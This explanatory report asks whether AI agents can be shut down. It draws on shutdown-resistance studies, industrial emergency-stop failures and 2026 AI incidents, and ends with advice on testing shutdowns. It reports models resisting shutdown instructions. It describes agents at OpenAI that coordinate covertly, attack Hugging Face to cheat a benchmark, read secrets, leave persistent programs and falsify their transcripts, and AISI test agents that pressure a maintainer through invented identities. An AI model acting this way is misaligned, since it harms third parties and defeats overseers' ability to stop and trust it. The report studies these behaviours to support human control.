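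He gives four reasons, based mainly on the thirteen-model study by Schlatter et al. It was one study of one task. The task involved no significant harm. Most of the resistance that remained after instructions to comply came from a single model. DeepMind's results suggest that clearer instructions can eliminate it.

The strongest criticism of these shutdown tests seems to be that none of them shows what a model would do if continuing would hurt people. A model that puts finishing a maths quiz ahead of a shutdown notice might act quite differently in that situation.

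The other reasons are weaker than they look. Biyani and colleagues have since found non-compliance in other tasks and other models, although mostly at low rates. The point about a single model depends on where the instruction to comply appears. Thorstad's figures for the other models come from runs with the instruction in the user's message. Schlatter et al. found that models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. According to BlueDot, Palisade recorded interference from o4-mini in 23.4% of runs with the instruction there. DeepMind's team wrote its clearer instructions after seeing how the model failed, but an operator has to write instructions before knowing which conflicts will arise.

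A commenter on the DeepMind study raised a broader objection. Shutdown prevents an agent from achieving almost any goal, so an agent that reasons well about its goal will tend to find reasons to avoid shutdown. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. On this view, Gemini's attempt to finish its maths problems is a small instance of the expected danger. An explicit instruction can override that behaviour in one case, but nobody can list every harmful step that a more capable system might find useful.

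One of the study's authors replied by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt the task in its instructions. In the general kind, training has made the model tend to preserve itself whatever its task. The author thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results, so the study neither supported nor ruled out the general kind. The author also argued that if developers can set a model's goals and limits in plain language, they can tell it that shutdown always comes first.

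The commenter answered that the danger doesn't require a lasting drive, because a model could work out in each session that staying on helps with its task. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether written instructions will keep controlling the goals of more capable models, which testing 2025 models on maths problems can't settle. Another commenter proposed a more informative experiment, in which the conflicting goal comes from training rather than the instructions. A member of DeepMind's team expected more resistance in that case.

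The retailer's operator can use the test results without resolving this, but the answer affects how well they apply to new situations. Clear priorities should prevent resistance in many of those situations if ambiguity is the whole explanation. But if the commenter is right, resistance could return whenever a new task gives the agent a reason to continue that the instructions don't address.

### Compliance and enforceability

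All these tests record how a model responds to a request or a notice. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that non-compliant models issued on the benchmarks. They note that a response in which the model chooses to stop doesn't establish that the process has shut down for good. They also note that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

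An operator may still be able to enforce a stop on a model with a poor compliance score. Qwen's score of 11.7% would matter for enforcement only if the agent could change the retailer's cloud settings or continue its work on machines the retailer doesn't control, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

A good score doesn't guarantee a complete shutdown either. Suppose the retailer's agent obeys 97% of stop messages but, as before, the refund queue is empty only 20% of the time. If nothing else can go wrong, a stop message ends all activity 19.4% of the time. Improving compliance to 99.7% would raise this only to 19.9%. Emptying the queue as part of every stop would raise it to 97%, even with the original agent, and the employee could deal with the remaining 3% by setting the number of copies to zero.

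## How have emergency stops in other industries performed when needed?

Operators have rarely had to stop an AI agent in a real emergency, but power stations, oil rigs and trading firms have a much longer history of needing their off switches. After some of the worst failures, official investigators published reports on what people had believed about the off switch, what earlier tests had covered and what happened when someone needed it.

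### Chernobyl: a shutdown that added power

The emergency shutdown of Chernobyl's fourth reactor began at 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, when neutron-absorbing rods started moving down into the core to stop the chain reaction. Alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, and the power kept rising until it destroyed the reactor.

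The rods probably helped cause this. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains that a length of graphite hung below the absorber on each rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water filled the channel below the graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up as the descending graphite pushed the water out. Engineers call this effect a "positive scram" (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

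The size of the effect depended on how far the other rods were already inserted. Operators tracked this with a reactivity margin, expressed as an equivalent number of rods still in the core, and the rules required at least 15. According to research after the accident, cited by a Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprinted, the shutdown slowed the reaction strongly at a margin of about 30, but at a margin of 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight of the 18 seconds that full insertion took.

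The operators thought the margin was there to help them keep the power evenly spread through the core. They didn't know that it also affected how the reactor would respond in an emergency. During a test that night they let it fall below 15, and they probably didn't know its value at the critical time. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

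Earlier tests had found the fault. In late 1983, engineers observed the effect while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and others observed it at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised design changes, but made none. The proposed limits on withdrawing rods never came into force either. According to the IAEA, many people apparently thought that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

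Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Steam forming as the flow of cooling water fell probably contributed, and the IAEA says only that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". It adds that the rods were too far out to have shut the reactor down quickly even without the graphite problem.

The need for electricity had also influenced the design of the shutdown system. The designers considered a sudden shutdown unacceptable in most emergencies because these plants supplied a large share of the power on their grids. They planned to drop all the rods only if the plant itself lost all power, and to lower the reactor's output in a controlled way in other emergencies.

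### Deepwater Horizon: an emergency system outside the weekly test

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had a blowout preventer as its emergency stop. This was a stack of valves and rams on top of the well, on the seabed. One of its last resorts was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drillpipe and seal the well. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well, the preventer failed to seal it, and 11 people died.

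The oil company BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, both required two barriers against a blowout during various stages of the work. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), they accepted an *open* blowout preventer as one of the two, assuming that the crew or the automatic systems could close it when necessary. Staff had misread a test of the cement at the bottom of the well, so the preventer was the only physical barrier that could have held back the oil and gas.

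If an explosion cut the rig's power, hydraulics and communications, a "deadman" system was designed to close the shear ram automatically. Either of its two control pods could do this alone. The blue pod failed because faulty wiring had drained a battery. In the yellow pod, faulty wiring made a valve's two coils work against each other, which would have kept the valve shut if both coils had power. But another battery had run down, which probably left one coil dead and allowed the other to open the valve. The CSB concluded that the yellow pod probably did trigger the ram that night.

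The blades still couldn't close fully, because the pipe had buckled and was off-centre in the preventer. The CSB concluded that when the crew first sealed the well, they created a large difference between the pressures inside and outside the pipe, which probably bent it. Other investigators had assumed that the pipe buckled days later, according to a CSB announcement. If the CSB is right, the crew's brief success in sealing the well prevented the emergency system from working minutes later.

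BP and Transocean tested the preventer every week, but only the parts they needed for daily drilling. Neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required tests of the deadman system. In the proof-test formula's terms, the weekly test had almost no coverage of the faults that mattered that night.

Someone could have found the wiring faults much earlier, since neither pod could have passed the manufacturer's factory test as wired. But a later test might not have revealed the yellow pod's fault, because the pod would have failed with both coils powered but probably passed with one battery flat.

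The buckling was harder to foresee. A test of the preventer on its own wouldn't have bent the pipe, and the CSB described the mechanism as previously unrecognised. But for months, until the day of the accident, the rig had also been using drillpipe beyond the ram's published cutting capability. Anyone could have discovered this by comparing the pipe with the manufacturer's figures.

### Knight Capital: a fix that spread the fault

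Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, used automated routing software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The cause was old code called Power Peg, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock trading. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the function that tracked when a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had switched on Power Peg, but a technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When 212 customer orders reached that server, Power Peg started, and because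 the function had been moved, it didn't stop when the orders were complete.

Knight's staff had checked the firm's controls the year before and concluded that the controls met the SEC's requirements. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After a disaster-recovery test in October 2011, staff accidentally left test data in use when trading resumed, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders.

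On 1 August, Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Senior staff saw a large volume of unexplained trades on a monitoring screen. The screen showed no trading limits and couldn't block orders, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers still contained the Power Peg code, so Power Peg started running there too.

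Undoing the latest change is a common response when software fails, and the technicians had little time to think. But they were trying to repair a running system rather than stop it, and success depended on knowing what else was on those servers. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges wouldn't have required understanding the fault.

Finding the fault beforehand would have taken little effort. The SEC thought that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. These findings come from a settlement in which Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying most of them (SEC, 2013).

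### Why some stops need a sequence

At Knight, a single disconnection would have stopped new orders, but the firm would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Other systems can't be stopped safely in one step. Perez explains why by comparing escalators, chemical plants and railways.

An escalator has the simplest kind of stop. Anyone nearby can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safer than continuing. But a sudden stop can throw riders forward, so engineers have built a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually for ordinary stops.

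A chemical plant needs a sequenced stop because it may contain material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting, which the running process keeps under control. Simply cutting the power may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore design the order of the steps in advance, and trained operators and automatic systems carry them out until the plant reaches a defined safe state.

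When a train makes an emergency stop, its crew also has to alert other drivers or the signalling system, because the train behind could hit it. An 1898 rule book for London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who ran over one had to stop and, if no further signal followed, assume there was danger. Crews later used a clip that connects the two rails electrically, which makes the signalling system treat that stretch of track as occupied.

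The accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, which Perez also describes, shows what can happen when people stop one part of a system without knowing what depends on it. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

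The firefighters had stopped the engine correctly, but they had also removed part of what was holding the train. An operator can do the same with software by shutting down a monitoring program that limits an agent's spending before shutting down the agent.

### Emotet: a removal that didn't last

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by criminals, who sold other criminals access to it. In January 2021, police forces in several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet. They redirected the infected computers to police servers and sent them an update that would delete Emotet in April. The operation was a success by most measures, but in November 2021 security researchers found that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected.

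Someone who checked in July would have found almost no Emotet activity and could reasonably have called the shutdown complete. It may have been complete, because the botnet didn't resume by itself. People rebuilt it after the police had removed the servers and the infections, because some of those who had the code were still free and had a reason to use it again.

The people who shut down Emotet were working against its owners. A retailer that wants to shut down its own agent controls the code, the accounts and the backups, and has no reason to rebuild it secretly. The comparison is closer if somebody has stolen a copy of the system, or if anyone can download the model. A milder form of the problem could occur within a company if a department that still wants the agent restarts it from a backup.

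### Stops that work

Official investigations are a poor guide to how often emergency stops fail, because investigators mostly study failures. Suppose an industry makes 10,000 emergency stops, 10 of them fail, and investigators publish a report on every failure but on only one in 1,000 successes. A reader would find about ten reports of each kind and might conclude that half of all emergency stops fail, when the true figure is 0.1%.

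Successful stops tend to leave only a log entry. According to Perez, one British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Occasionally a success becomes known by accident. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it because it had disturbed the controllers, which went into their safe state and shut the plant down.

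Nuclear reactors have one of the best-documented records. They sometimes shut down automatically for ordinary reasons, such as a turbine fault, and each shutdown is a real demand on the breakers and rods. Studies for the US nuclear regulator in the late 1990s put the chance of a failure like the ones at Salem at very roughly 1 in 100,000 per demand, though it varied considerably between reactor designs.

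The analysts reached that figure by collecting records of failures in individual parts, such as breakers and relays, and combining them in a model of the whole system, rather than by counting failed shutdowns. By the zero-failure bound, it would take about 300,000 shutdowns without a failure to show directly that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Modeling is a sensible method, but the resulting estimate covers only the kinds of failure included in the model. At Chernobyl, the control rods moved as designed and still sped up the reaction, so records of broken parts wouldn't have revealed the problem.

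The reactor record suggests that people can build emergency stops that work nearly every time, at least when the equipment changes slowly, the stops are needed fairly often and someone investigates each failure. The Deepwater Horizon's deadman system was not needed often, and Knight had no emergency stop for its router.

### Lessons for AI agents

Knight's experience applies almost directly to AI agents, which also act quickly through outside accounts. If the retailer's agent starts issuing unrequested refunds, the employee should first block payments using a control outside the agent, then look for the cause. Going back to last month's version may not stop the problem, because that version could have permissions or scheduled jobs that nobody remembers.

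Chernobyl's emergency shutdown button was least reliable when nearly all the control rods were withdrawn, which was when the operators needed it. An agent may likewise be harder to stop when it has a long queue and many helpers running, which is also when a fault is likely to do the most damage. The retailer should find out what its shutdown does in the worst state its rules allow. If a test reveals a fault in the shutdown, someone has to be responsible for fixing it or for keeping the system out of the state where it matters.

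The dangers of a sudden stop apply less to AI agents. An agent that only reads and writes data holds no heat or pressure, so cutting it off won't cause an explosion. A sudden stop may leave records incomplete, such as a refund that the customer has received but the database doesn't show. Staff can usually correct these records later, so in an emergency it makes sense to stop the agent first. But if the agent controls machinery or a service that people can't safely lose, the operator may need to shut it down in a set order, as chemical plants do.

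In many plants, a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. Software also tends to have the opposite default, as with the retailer's cloud service, which restarts the agent. Credentials that expire unless someone renews them would give the agent the safer default, but after Lac-Mégantic it would be wise to check first whether any safeguard uses the same credentials.

The reactor failure rate doesn't apply to AI agents, because it comes from many similar plants whose shutdown equipment stayed much the same for years, whereas an agent may get a new model or tool every month. But AI operators can practise shutdowns on copies of a system, which nobody could do with a reactor or an oil well.

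None of the machines in these accidents could work out how its off switch operated and act to defeat it. People resisted the shutdown of the Emotet botnet and restored it in less than a year. An operator whose AI agent might resist shutdown therefore can't rely on a failure rate from equipment that never resists.

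## What have real attempts to stop AI systems shown?

On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic cut off every user of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence work.

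### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials called Anthropic at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Both models stayed up. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a written directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing the two models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

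Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to the monitoring service IsDown (2026), and Axios reports that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. The withdrawal took about nine hours from the phone call and about four and a half from the written order. Officials spent much of the time before the order trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everybody because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. When an operator can't limit a shutdown to the users it concerns, stopping disrupts more people, so the operator needs a stronger suspicion of a fault to justify it.

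The stop also required action by Amazon, whose cloud business sold access to both models. At 9:26 pm, the cloud business announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Firms further down the chain didn't have to do anything. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to Anthropic, reported the next morning that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

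This is good evidence that a company that hosts a model can withdraw it within hours, even when the model is deployed to hundreds of millions of people, as Anthropic said this one was. It is evidence of enforceability because nobody had to ask the model to stop.

Closing the services was enough because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the computers that ran the models. The case doesn't show that anyone could have stopped copies held elsewhere. If Anthropic had published the models' weights (the numbers a copy needs in order to run), anyone who had downloaded them could have kept running the models. The government could have sent Anthropic the same directive, but Anthropic couldn't have shut down those copies. The same applies to stolen weights.

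The withdrawal also may not have stopped the agents that customers had built on these models. Amazon told customers in its notice that they could continue using its other models "in full confidence". If the retailer's agent had run on Fable 5 with another model as a backup, it could have kept issuing refunds after a short pause.

Whether the government should have ordered the stop is a separate question. Anthropic found that all eight of the other models it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced the capability available in the world. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

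Restoring access took longer than removing it. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

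Anthropic knew exactly what it had to switch off. In July, OpenAI had agents attacking another company for days without knowing it.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant the agents to work alone, and some of their tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents began using an unauthorised message board to look for ways to cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the test was scored. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

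The timeline below combines their findings with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Activity | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | Missed detection | An OpenAI team sees agents using the messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–6 July | Accidental interruption | Heavy use by agents brings down the service that holds the messages, and OpenAI replaces it |
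| 7–8 July | Activity resumes | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Attack | Agents find Hugging Face credentials, then run their own code on its servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 UTC | Unexplained interruption | Many agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Interruption by the victim | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 13–19 July | Activity elsewhere | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems |
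| 16 July | Disclosure | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Detection and containment | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Attribution | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | Disclosure | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. It could do this because it controlled its own servers and keys. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's account they had been using as a base. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies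 were dealing with the same incident.

Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who was running the agents, but a complete shutdown required that knowledge. Only OpenAI could end the runs, and until 19 July it didn't know it needed to. In the six days after the lockout, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also read 956 stored secrets during the incident, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Hugging Face's engineers would have seen the attack end on 13 July and had no way to tell that the same group of agents was still active elsewhere.

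They might also have overestimated the effect of their lockout. Activity on the message board had already fallen sharply by then because so many agents had stopped early the previous day, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed these agents, since so many stopped together without having discussed running out of time, but they don't know what it was. As at Salem, where the operator acted quickly, one interruption makes it hard to tell how well another would have worked alone.

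Three of the remaining agents wrote about the lockout. One considered getting a new access token but decided to wait. Another thought the errors came from an overloaded service and also waited, and a third posted on the message board that its access was dead. None of them had received an instruction to stop, so their responses aren't evidence of compliance. An agent that mistakes a lockout for an outage may try again later, and Hugging Face's lockout worked only while the keys stayed revoked.

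### The stop that nobody meant

OpenAI had interrupted the agents once before, by accident. After the outage on 4 July, its security team paused a number of tests, closed a known security hole and replaced the affected service. This also erased the message board. Other OpenAI staff had seen the messages in late May, but OpenAI writes that the people leading the July response weren't aware of their significance.

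The tests restarted on the evening of 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again within about twenty hours, and the board they would use to organise the attack appeared six hours after that. The repairs had removed one set of messages, but the models that had learned to leave them went straight back to similar tasks.

Anthropic and the government restored Fable 5 after changing what had prompted the withdrawal. OpenAI restarted the run after fixing the outage and the access problem it knew about. That was reasonable given what the security team knew, but the fixes didn't address why agents were communicating. OpenAI now says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

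The investigators also found signs that stopping an agent might not stop every program it had started. Some agents left small programs behind to send information to the message board after the agents had finished their tasks. Wijk and colleagues couldn't reliably count how often these programs worked. In one case, a background program posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's record ended. The program may have kept running after the agent stopped, or the record may be missing its last few hours.

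In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had also tampered with the system so that the transcript showed one action when a different one had taken place. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases. An operator who confirms a shutdown from the agent's own log would have no protection against such tampering, so the check needs a source the agent can't edit, such as the payment company's records in the retailer's case.

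Agents working together also did things that none could have done alone, partly because some would fail their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* gives this as the reason for running shutdown drills on teams of agents rather than on one agent at a time.

The independent investigation also has limits. Its three authors spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to search the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or anything after 13 July, so the detection, attribution and containment in the timeline rest mainly on OpenAI's own account.

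### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read many of its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors could have shortened the incident, but OpenAI hadn't switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident.

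An alert alone doesn't stop anything. In the late-May sighting, a warning reached people who didn't act on it. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would have helped at Knight Capital.

Half an hour is still a fairly long time for a large group of agents. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 200 every half hour. But the board ran for almost eleven days before OpenAI's alert, so even a response that took the full 30 minutes would have been a great improvement. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without human involvement. That would remove the half-hour delay but make the accuracy of the alerts more important, because every false alarm would then stop something.

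### The AISI incident

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its tests were targeting real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a total of 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents did not escape from a sandbox, because AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

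On the morning of 28 July, a security monitor flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

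The full review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The earliest dated from 25 July, so the agents had been acting outside their task for between 2.25 and 3.5 days before the alert. Stopping them took an hour at most. An instant off switch would have shortened the episode by less than 2%, but a monitor that caught the first action could have ended it almost three days sooner. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now building monitors that watch evaluations as they run.

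During those days, other people, rather than an off switch, kept the agent from causing harm. The agent invented several online identities and used them to press the open-source project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. Someone else suspected the code was malicious and opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

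Ending the runs also didn't remove everything the agents had put online. One agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and agents in later runs had found and used them before the alert. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the messages and code, to remove what remained. The retailer would face a similar clean-up if its agent had opened an account with the courier company, because stopping the agent wouldn't close the account.

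### Where the time went

The published accounts report no case in which an off switch failed once someone with the power to stop the system decided to do so. Most of the delay came before that decision, and the cause was different each time. In the Fable 5 case, two parties disagreed about whether to stop. AISI didn't notice for about three days. At OpenAI, one team noticed in May, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. In July, Hugging Face knew about an attack but couldn't identify its source.

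Running more of the retailer's engineer's shutdown tests would not have helped with any of this, because they start when she decides to press the button. To cover the earlier steps, she could ask a colleague to make a copy of the agent misbehave at an unannounced time, then measure how long people take to notice, identify the system responsible and get permission to stop it.

These cases don't show that off switches for AI agents are reliable. Three organisations used them in a handful of cases, with expert staff, on models running on computers that they or their partners controlled. By the zero-failure bound, three successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. The cases are also known only because the organisations noticed and published them, so published incidents will tend to understate how long agents can run undetected.

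### What 1,213 incidents add

Perez collected a much larger set of about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies coded each one independently, following a protocol fixed in advance. After exclusions, 1,213 incidents remained, and the analysis found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them.

In incidents where a stop had been possible but none took place, the analysis found that what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. This makes some sense. If a chatbot spreads false claims about someone, its owner can easily take it offline, but the victim may have no way to make the owner do so. If a delivery robot is rolling towards a pedestrian, the pedestrian clearly has the right to stop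 it but may have no button within reach to do so.

The 80% is the share of incidents in which the system was not stopped. In many of those, nobody may have tried to stop it, so the figure does not measure how often off switches fail. The data also include only incidents that involved harm, which leaves out cases in which someone stopped a system before it hurt anyone. If there were one such case for each incident in the data, people would have stopped the system in 60% of all cases instead of 20%. Including incidents that nobody noticed or reported would lower that percentage, and there is no good way to count either group.

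Machine coding adds another kind of error, because a language model can code only what an incident's description contains. A journalist writing about a harmful chatbot may not mention that the company switched it off a week later. If people stopped 30% of these systems but the descriptions mentioned only two-thirds of the stops, the models would find stops in 20% of incidents. Using two models from different companies guards against mistakes specific to one model, but not against gaps in the descriptions, because both models would read the same incomplete text and agree on the wrong answer. Judgements about what was missing when nobody stopped a system are weaker still, since they depend on inferring how a stop that never happened could have worked.

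The broad contrast between kinds of harm is probably more reliable than the 80% figure, because missing stops could create that contrast only if they were much more common for some harms than for others. An operator still can't use the contrast to work out how likely a particular agent is to stop.

On AI agents, Perez's result seems to conflict with the July incidents, in which OpenAI and AISI had the technical means to end their runs and only needed to know that they should. But both were running the agents themselves, while many people harmed by an agent are in Hugging Face's position. They can block it from their own systems if they notice it in time, but they can't end it. If the retailer's agent flooded the courier company with false complaints, the courier could block the retailer's account within minutes, but the agent would still be sending refunds to customers.

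## How can an operator test a shutdown before it is needed?

In September 2026, an automatic stop failed at OpenAI. An agent in a training run had found a gap in its network filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should stop, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. If OpenAI had tested the shutdown by triggering the monitor on purpose, it might have discovered the faulty stop and the staff's uncertainty without an incident.

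The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on 20 August about stopping agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, besides stopping the agent's own process, operators may also need controls that cut its network access and its connection to the computers running the language model. The NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace this interim advice.

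An operator can find out what a shutdown would leave running by starting with tests that remove nothing and working up to a full stop of the live system. The early tests take little effort and find many of the faults that would otherwise turn up during an outage. Cutting an agent off from its model stops it from choosing new actions, and cutting off its network stops it from acting on anyone else's systems, but neither cancels a refund that the payment company has already accepted.

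### Making a list

An inventory for the retailer would list every agent, scheduled job, credential and outside service, with the name of someone responsible for each. A dependency map adds the connections between them. The map shows what the agent depends on to run, and so where an operator might cut it off, as well as what will be disrupted when it stops.

Such lists soon go out of date. In joint guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend keeping a registry of agents, comparing it regularly with the agents that are live, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Suppose the retailer's registry lists 14 agents, its cloud accounts show 16 running, and the bill from its model provider shows 17 keys in use. The retailer then has at least two unregistered agents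 to explain. The bill is easier to interpret if each agent has its own key, as Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*.

In the same article, Guy Bourgault of the services firm Concentrix recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it. This would catch anything the agent does daily or weekly. But a job that runs once a quarter has about a two-thirds chance of falling within those 60 days, and a yearly job has about a one-in-six chance. Reading the schedules would catch both, if the engineer knows where all the schedules are.

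The list should also include ways the agent could come back after a shutdown. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want operators to map and restrict "persistence" mechanisms, such as code that relaunches a program or reopens its access later. The retailer's restart setting belongs on the list, even though nobody set it up with bad intentions.

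SANS, a security training organisation, suggests a quick way to check whether an inventory is useful. Staff pick a random service account (a login that belongs to a program) and time how long it takes to find out what the account can reach and what it has done in the last 90 days. If that takes two days, the inventory won't help much in an emergency.

An inventory can't show how the parts will behave once someone starts removing them, and it leaves out any part that nobody knew to look for. Making one carries little risk to the service. But a complete list of credentials would be very useful to an attacker, so the retailer shouldn't keep it anywhere the agent can read.

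### A drill on a copy

On a copy, staff can stop the agent in the middle of its work without any customer losing a refund. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill in which an agent carries out harmless simulated changes and staff withdraw its permission halfway through. The work includes a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, so that something is waiting when the permission ends. For the retailer's agent, the drill could go as follows:

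1. Engineers build a copy of the agent and its helpers, with invented customers and a payment account that records refunds without moving money. They replace every live credential with a test one.
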